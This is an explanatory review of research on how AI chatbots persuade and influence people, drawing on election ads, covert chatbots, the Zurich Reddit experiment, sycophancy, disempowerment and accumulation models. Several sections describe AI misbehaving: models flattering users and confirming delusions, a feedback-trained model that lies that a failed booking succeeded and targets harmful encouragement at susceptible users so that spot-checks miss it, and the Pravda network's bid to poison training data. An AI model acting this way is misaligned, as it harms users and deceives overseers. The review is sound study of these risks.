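Schroeder and colleagues also cite the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant to be picked up by the programs that collect training data for language models. NPR's results suggest that efforts of this kind have had limited success. But NPR used stories less than a year old, so it probably tested what chatbots find on the web more than what they learned in training.

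The best-known precedent, the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, had little measurable effect. One percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say the case shows the limits of human-run operations, which are costly and slow to adapt, and they expect AI to remove those limits. Simon, Altay and Mercier think the audience was small because few people wanted the material. If they are right, AI accounts that can post nonstop might still mostly reach the same 1%, but no experiment has yet settled this.

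The larger harms are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one person could run thousands of personas, test millions of variations on a message and drive journalists out of public life through harassment. In the extreme case, swarms of these personas could weaken trust in courts and electoral commissions until voters accept a postponed election. The researchers call these pathways "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond, and they cite no case in which a full swarm changed public opinion.

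Some operators may want the public to discover their fake accounts, because people who know that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. This predicted harm doesn't require anyone to believe a falsehood, so experiments that measure belief in a particular claim would miss it.

### When falsehood is the cause of the harm

Misinformation and AI influence are the same risk when people cause harm because they believe a false claim. According to New Atlas, the false claim that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America in 2020. An accurate chatbot could not have made that claim, and people who were successfully corrected would no longer have that reason to burn a mast.

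Falsehood matters much less to persuasion when honest evidence exists on both sides. Chatbots campaigning for and against a higher pension age could each change opinions with accurate but selective figures. The chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories also use accurate, one-sided arguments, but their conclusion fits the evidence as a whole.

Conspiracy theories are an unusually favourable test of telling a model to be accurate. Most of the facts count against them, which is presumably why GPT-4o sometimes switched to arguing against them when it had to be truthful. A model arguing about pensions or recommending a novel could usually find true claims to support its case, so the two-thirds reduction that Costello and colleagues measured probably overstates how much the same instruction would weaken political or commercial persuasion.

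## Evidence from field experiments, elections and influence operations

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to read what a chatbot wrote. Outside a study, a persuader also needs exposure, which depends on how many people a message reaches, how often, and whether they pay attention. Effects have been much smaller, or undetectable, where attention was not guaranteed. Some of this evidence comes from a large randomised experiment, but much of it comes from election results and detected propaganda campaigns.

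### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most direct test, Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot they could consult about anything and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot was custom-built to argue covertly against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

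Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The true covert effect could be zero, or it could be as large as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation. This rough calculation assumes that the three groups were the same size, which would give a simple comparison between two of them a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin.

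How to interpret the small average depends on how often people brought up the policy. A chatbot that waits for the subject can't persuade someone who only wants recipes and help with spreadsheets. Suppose that a covert argument was just as persuasive as an open conversation, but only some users ever encountered one. The share of users needed to produce the observed average would be

$$\frac{0.034}{0.36} \approx 9\%$$

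The average would be the same if every user discussed the policy and the covert arguments were about a tenth as persuasive, so the average alone can't show which explanation is right. If few people raised the policy, the chatbot mainly lacked opportunities to persuade them, and one that steered conversations towards the policy might have had a larger effect. If most people raised it, arguments slipped into ordinary answers are weak.

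Timing may also explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect presumably had little time to fade, whereas some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old. But if 36% to 42% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, as in the British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would still be 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

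Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a strong objection to using laboratory results to predict what a campaign's chatbot would achieve. It applies less to an assistant with a slant on many subjects, because the experiment tested only one policy. The comparison group also used an ordinary chatbot, so any slant that ordinary chatbots already have would have affected both groups and would not appear in the result.

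### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They didn't tell the users. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the released archive, which contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

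For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, and an AI judge compared them in a tournament. The system posted the winning reply on the forum after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and others drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which AI models had inferred from the user's earlier posts. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on comments that had changed minds on the forum. They instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

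The accounts claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of the comments. One account claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social problems better than most political analysts. Three quarters of the comments cited outside authorities such as laws or research, and 93% disagreed with the user or challenged a premise. Jaidka and Ahmed report that most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority. Their comparison is approximate because an AI model labelled the comments and the human figures come from studies of other discussions.

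The experiment had already finished when the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, although their abstract describes it as halted after an ethical backlash. The moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected that they had not consented, that the accounts had invented identities and profiled users, and that the forum banned undisclosed automation. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The draft paper was taken offline, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

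*The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that AI comments outperformed humans at changing minds. The evidence for this is weak. The forum measures success in deltas, which users award to comments that changed their view, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. A delta shows that a user chose to reward a comment, but not how far their opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

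Outsiders can't check whether tailoring the replies helped, because the released archive doesn't show which model or method produced each comment. Forum members also questioned whether the researchers could verify that humans, and not other bots, were replying. The invented identities make the comparison with humans even harder. A user who awarded a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have been persuaded more by the false credentials than by the argument, and a human commenter willing to lie might have gained the same advantage.

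Even if the result were reliable, it would apply to an unusual audience. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI accounts did not have to win their attention. The accounts were, however, able to take part in the forum for four months before their operators disclosed the experiment.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns began spending heavily on AI-generated advertisements before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group in Connecticut that tracks political advertising, counted them several times. WSHU's *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (2026) gives the May and September counts. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) gives the October count, and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* gives the last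 pre-election figures.

| Count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | At least $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last count before the election | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million |

The project found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 election cycle. The true totals for 2026 are probably higher than those in the table. Erika Franklin Fowler, the project's co-director, told WSHU that campaigns disclose little about their use of AI, and only 27% of the advertisements in the October count carried a disclaimer. Republican candidates and their supporters accounted for more than 90% of the spending in the last count.

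Many of those candidates lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes an advertisement from Mike Rogers, a Republican who ran for the Senate in Michigan, in which his opponent and other left-wing politicians hide inside a Trojan horse. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks such advertisements failed partly because they were absurd, and true stories from real people work better. A programmer in Texas told NHPR he remembered thinking one AI advertisement was clearly fake but couldn't recall what was in it.

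Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to the laboratory experiments. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters contacted by one campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour of texting may involve only a few minutes of attention, since people often answer between other tasks.

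#### What the election result can show

Tadepalli argues that these elections are evidence against powerful AI persuasion in the real world. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who used them most. Polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

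This result counts against a very large effect. If AI advertising had shifted voters by ten points towards Republicans, something else would have had to move them even further the other way. But the result can't rule out an effect of less than one percentage point, which Vargiu and Nai consider realistic for political advertising. If AI advertisements gained Republicans half a point, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 4.5 points instead of 4 without them. Nobody could see that difference in the final result, because polls can be wrong for many other reasons, such as bad guesses about who will turn out.

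Polls already include some of the persuasion that Tadepalli is looking for. A voter won over by an advertisement in August would have reported the new preference to a pollster in October, and so would not have contributed to a late swing. About a quarter of the spending in the last count appeared after 11 October, so late advertisements were only part of the campaign.

The national pattern also does not show what would have happened without the advertisements. Campaigns choose where to spend, and a candidate who is falling behind may spend more, which could make effective advertising look ineffective. A campaign could learn much more by running its AI advertisements in randomly chosen districts and comparing the results with those in the other districts.

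Some AI advertisements may have been meant to mobilise supporters or raise money. New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggests that AI advertisements are probably better at both than at changing votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). Opinion polls wouldn't show the money raised. They might show higher turnout among supporters, but only if pollsters predicted turnout well.

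A bigger difficulty is that most of the spending bought static messages, such as the Trojan horse advertisement, while the laboratory results Tadepalli wants to test mostly come from conversations. The text-message campaign is therefore more relevant than the $187 million in spending, although it is a single example and its main failure was that people didn't reply.

AI could also make an advertisement less effective if viewers resent its use. In an AAPC Foundation survey cited by UA.News, 73% of respondents considered AI-made images and videos in political advertising unacceptable. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures how attitudes change when people have no choice but to see the message. These studies don't measure whether people consider the outreach legitimate, which may affect whether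 they respond at all.

Public dislike of AI advertisements may matter less as the technology improves. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NHPR that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell them from conventional ones. AI advertisements are also cheaper to make. The advertising producer Fred Davis estimates that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK. A campaign could spend the savings on reaching more viewers.

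### Influence operations that companies caught

People who run influence operations have fewer scruples than election campaigners, and some have state backing. Companies that sell AI models can see part of this activity because the operators use their products. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, described five operations. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread beyond its original audience. Many faked popularity by using ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

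That report is now old, and models were less persuasive in 2024 than in 2026, but Bengio and colleagues' 2026 review also found little evidence that such content spread widely. Tadepalli also describes an investigation in which the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts opposing export controls and arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be able to sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but he offers no measurement of their effect.

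Published cases can't show how common successful operations are. OpenAI can only report operations that it detects, and it would have no record of an operator using an open model on private computers. An operation may also have failed because a company closed its accounts early. Reach is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a post could reach millions of people without persuading them, and a private message could persuade one important official.

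Tadepalli adds that he sees many bots on social media but no sign that they persuade people. This is weak evidence, because people notice the clumsy bots. A successful covert account would pass as an ordinary user, as the accounts in the Reddit experiment did, so not noticing any is little evidence that none exist. The stronger evidence against large effects is that known operations have repeatedly struggled to find an audience, even though governments with ample resources ran some of them for years.

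### Few replies, and the cost of a persuaded voter

The reply rate from the midterms shows how exposure limits persuasion. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 people and 1.7% of them reply. Suppose also that the conversation moves those 1,700 people by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as the conversations in the British laboratory experiments. The other 98,300 people don't move. Across everyone whom the campaign texted, the average shift is

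$$0.017 \times 10 = 0.17 \text{ points}$$

A fixed message that moved every recipient by 0.2 points would have a slightly larger average effect than the chatbot. If the chatbot were five times as persuasive, moving those who replied by an implausible 50 points, the average effect would still be only 0.85 points. If ten times as many people replied, the average would reach 1.7 points even if the chatbot's arguments were no better.

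Ten points may also be too high an estimate for real campaigns. People who answer a political text may already support the candidate or may want to argue, and they can stop replying at any time. But someone who chooses to reply may be more interested than a paid survey participant.

Changes on a scale affect an election only if they change how people vote. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author on the British and election experiments, says about one in 25 American participants changed their stated vote. He cautions that a stated intention isn't a vote. At that rate, the 1,700 conversations would change about 68 people's stated intentions.

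A low reply rate can limit how many intentions a campaign changes without making each change expensive. If each text cost 3 cents, an invented price, the campaign would spend $3,000 to change those 68 intentions, or about $44 each. But changing 10,000 intentions would require texting nearly 15 million people.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues have estimated the cost more carefully. Simon quotes prices from their work of $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded with AI and $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, or 10,000 without it. That is a useful advantage, but persuading voters with AI is still far from free, even though the text is cheap to generate.

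The estimate appears in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one experiment, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 43-second video of a real person arguing for a position, or chatted with an AI for up to 500 seconds. The topics were the minimum wage, university fees for illegal immigrants and transgender people's access to toilets. The researchers asked participants for their opinions immediately afterwards.

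A campaign usually needs people to stay persuaded until they vote. If the effects faded as they did in Britain, each person still persuaded after a month would cost between $114 and $208. The cost per person would also rise for traditional methods if their effects faded, so this calculation doesn't show which approach is cheaper in the long run.

Newer models may reduce the cost of persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025, and found that newer models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. But the advertisements were videos of human advocates lasting 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots had up to 500 seconds. Participants in an experiment have already agreed to give that extra time, and a campaign would have to get voters to do the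 same.

### Campaign messages and everyday assistants

The text-message campaign supports Simon and Tadepalli's view that laboratory experiments overstate the risk because attention is scarce outside the laboratory. The campaign's chatbot may have been very persuasive, but more than 98% of the intended audience never engaged with it. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments volunteer for long, detailed conversations and trust the AI as a source by default, whereas a canvasser may be turned away at the door.

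An everyday AI assistant already has its users' attention, and they may also accept what it tells them. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic-language news report, describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 people in the United States. Users disputed the answer in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%.

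These figures don't prove that users believed the answers. Someone who doubts a chatbot may close the window or check another source without saying so. Many of the answers may also have been correct and uncontroversial, such as instructions for registering to vote. The researchers caution that their participants may not represent all American users. Still, people rarely seem to treat an assistant as an opponent in a debate, as they might a campaign's chatbot.

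Kalla's experiment is the best evidence on this point because it combined an everyday chatbot with a hidden political aim, and the effect was tiny. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects a slanted assistant to transform opinions within weeks. Yet a tiny effect on every user can exceed a large effect on a few. Suppose that everyone who replies to a campaign's texts responds as strongly as the people in Kalla's open conversation, where 21 in 100 changed their answer to the policy question. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign changes

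$$100{,}000 \times 0.017 \times 0.21 = 357 \text{ answers}$$

If the 1-point covert effect is real, the slanted assistant would change 1,000 answers among 100,000 users, nearly three times as many. If the effect is a chance result, the assistant might change none. The answers are opinions on one policy, so changing them would not necessarily change votes.

The company that runs a popular assistant could also make it behave in ways that Kalla didn't test, such as raising political subjects unprompted. Users might then become suspicious or leave. An experiment that randomly varied how often an assistant brings up a policy would show whether bringing it up more often persuades people more, or whether they learn to ignore it.

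## Influence through everyday use over months and years

Unlike Kalla's chatbot, most chatbots have no hidden political aim, but Altman worries that they could still influence their enormous audience. He gave the mild example of people starting to write like chatbots.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people have started to talk like chatbots. Speech is better evidence of this than writing, because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them. The revised paper covers podcasts up to April 2026. To exclude scripted shows, the researchers kept only the 824,634 episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and a trained classifier labelled the audio as spontaneous.

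The researchers identified the words ChatGPT favours by asking OpenAI's models to polish texts that people had written before its release, and counting which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top. For each favoured word, they then built a comparison from words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their estimate of ChatGPT's effect is the difference in use between the favoured word and its comparison after that date.

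Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% higher than in the comparison. The share was roughly 30% higher in education and business podcasts, but no higher in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a reliable margin. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trend at machine-learning conferences, where speakers began to use words such as "significant" more often.

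Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the comparison level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. By then the word was a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common than before, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

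People pick up words from each other about as much as they did from the chatbot. Saying "mug" also takes no effort and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. The results show that a chatbot can change a habit without the person noticing, but a belief about the death penalty may be much harder to change this way.

### Writing assistants with a slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions that independent judges found in the posts and what the writers said they believed in a survey afterwards.

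A larger study followed in March 2026. The abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an AI assistant suggested biased endings to their sentences. Their attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, called the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" because few people realise it is happening.

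For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them took up much of the effort that would normally go into thinking of ideas and putting them into words. The writers felt fully in control because they could change anything. But someone who only accepts or rejects suggestions may never work out what they would have written alone.

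Differences in exposure may partly explain why Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed anyone's views in eight weeks, while slanted writing assistants had a larger effect. Everyone with a slanted writing assistant had to write about the topic on which it was slanted, whereas users of Kalla's chatbot encountered its slant only if they brought up the policy. The writing studies also surveyed people soon after they had written, before much of the effect could fade. An assistant that mostly helps with routine emails would have far fewer chances to influence anyone's politics.

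### How training on approval can reward flattery

The researchers slanted these assistants on purpose, but training can also produce a slant by accident. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. The usual training process, simplified, has four steps.

1. A developer trains a model to predict text, so that it can write many different answers to a question.
2. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
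3. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices and give each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding, and 55% of raters prefer an answer that takes his side. The preference model learns to give that answer a slightly higher score. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would then take his side every time. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into consistent behaviour. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, and they now also train on material generated from written principles, but human approval still plays a large part.

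#### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much chatbots flatter users and how that flattery affects them. Given requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts on which the community had answered yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Because of this selection, the test could detect models being too lenient but not too harsh. The community's judgements may also be wrong.

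The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had made the chatbot either about as sycophantic as commercial products or not sycophantic.

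| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The percentages compare average ratings after the sycophantic reply with those after the other reply. For real conflicts, they amount to about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. It made no reliable difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a human had written it. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues report that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person, or their point of view, less often, which they offer as a possible explanation for the difference in ratings.

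The experiments had no control group that went without advice, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people humbler, and the sycophantic one may have changed them less than the percentages suggest. The researchers also asked what participants intended to do, not whether anyone later apologised.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that removes the flattery may therefore lose customers to one that keeps it. The next round of training on users' approval ratings could also bring the flattery back.

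#### Learning to find the susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what could happen if a company trained a model directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from other language models that played the users.

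In one setting, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when the chatbot supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The chatbot learned to identify the susceptible users from the background information it received, even without an explicit statement that they were gullible, and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. A developer who checked a random sample of its conversations would mostly see good advice, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original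 model.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful encouragement, though they improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, which is harder to spot.

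All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show how common such users are or whether a commercial chatbot has learned to target them. But it does show that training on feedback as ordinary as a thumbs-up can produce manipulation, even if no one at the company wants it.

### People who hand their judgement to Claude

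In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, or if their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Relying on an expert or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars isn't disempowering in itself.

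Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion and checked for signs of actual harm.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
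|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude again and again | None detected |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software.

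In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed that family members or intelligence services were persecuting the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Most users who acted on such beliefs showed no regret. Others sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". The problem was often that users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. Invented facts were rarely the cause.

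Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases daily. These cases have the potential for harm but may not cause any. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may already know what they want to tell their partner, and a friend might have given worse advice.

The method is also fairly rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a "moderate" case could easily be a "mild" one. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed slow changes over months and any regret a user never reported to Claude. The results come from one company's product, and that company's model did the rating.

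#### Ratings, trends and dependence

The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people like flattery. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it received a lower share than average.

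A further test weakens the idea that training on approval always pushes models towards flattery. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. At least at this company, the preference model neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

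Potentially disempowering conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations during that year, especially after May 2025. The reason is unclear. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people left ratings about mistakes and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

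Some users seemed unable to manage without Claude, and asked it whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with at least moderate reliance came from people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals. Claude might have displaced that support, but people without support are also more likely to turn to a chatbot. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts or kinds of chatbot use and follow them for months.

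### Whether small effects add up

The case for worrying about everyday influence usually rests on accumulation: a push too small to notice, repeated for years, could become a large change. Whether it does depends on how quickly each push fades. Suppose that a chatbot moves someone's opinion by $p$ points every month, and that a share $r$ of any earlier change survives each month. After $n$ months the total is

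$$p\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = p\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

Since $r$ is less than 1, the term $r^n$ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches a limit of

$$\frac{p}{1-r}$$

In the follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after ten months. If the effect faded at a steady rate, with a fraction $r$ remaining after each month, then $r^{10} = 0.15$ and $r$ is about 0.83. The total effect of equal monthly pushes would then approach a limit of about 5.8 times a single push (5.6 times if 14% remained). The total would reach 90% of that limit after a year, and further years would add little.

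Kalla's result gives a rough idea of $p$. The covert chatbot moved opinions by about 1 percentage point in eight weeks. If that was the sum of two monthly pushes, each was worth about 0.55 points, and the limit would be

$$0.55 \times 5.8 \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

That could decide a close referendum, but it is far below the 21 points that one openly persuasive conversation produced on the same question. If Kalla's small effect was due to chance, the limit is zero.

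The formula assumes that opinions fade at a steady rate, and the evidence suggests they don't. In the British experiments of 2025, only about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet 15% was. The two figures come from different experiments, but together they suggest that most of an effect disappears quickly and the rest lasts much longer. This matters a great deal for the total. If 15% of every push were permanent, there would be no limit at all, and ten years of monthly pushes would leave a change of at least

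$$120 \times 0.15\,p = 18\,p$$

Ten months of data can't show whether the remainder is permanent or just slow to fade.

A second assumption is that each push adds as much as the one before. Repeated arguments may lose their force, since someone who has heard the case for a policy ten times has little left to learn from it. Users may also notice the slant and start to resist, as speakers apparently did with "delve". But repetition could also strengthen the influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided 300 times whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in about a third of cases, and the interaction increased the bias in their own judgements. This result may not carry over to politics, because few people have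 firm opinions about whether strangers' faces look sad.

AI influence can also push people in opposite directions, leaving a society's average opinion unchanged. Sycophancy can do this because it reinforces what each user already thinks. If two neighbours quarrel over a fence and each consults a flattering chatbot, their quarrel may get worse while their average opinion stays the same. A survey that tracked only the average would miss this effect.

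The formula does not include people's influence on one another. In a computer simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one highly connected source spread to people who had never had contact with it. A chatbot's influence could likewise reach people who don't use one, although friends who disagree might cancel it out.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence over society without changing their minds about anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

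"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy's output, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

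If AI does more of the work people do now, at lower cost, the need for people shrinks. Companies that insist on human workers and managers lose business to those that don't. Workers then have less income to spend and less power to strike, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in the others, because rich companies can pay to influence both laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and might even die out.

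Harmful ideologies have always needed human believers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any. The paper describes a harmless early case, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

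Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on Anthropic's study of Claude conversations. That study suggests how the process might start. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If AI users work faster but let the AI decide what matters, their success could spread values they don't hold.

The argument depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stays poor at some essential work, the people who do that work keep their bargaining power. Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may eventually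 compete for the new jobs as well.

Their claim about states is also open to dispute. Oil gives a government revenue that depends little on its citizens' work, and many oil-rich governments are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway's government is responsive, probably because the country was already a democracy when it found oil. Strong institutions can apparently outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, although Norway still needs its people for almost everything except oil revenue.

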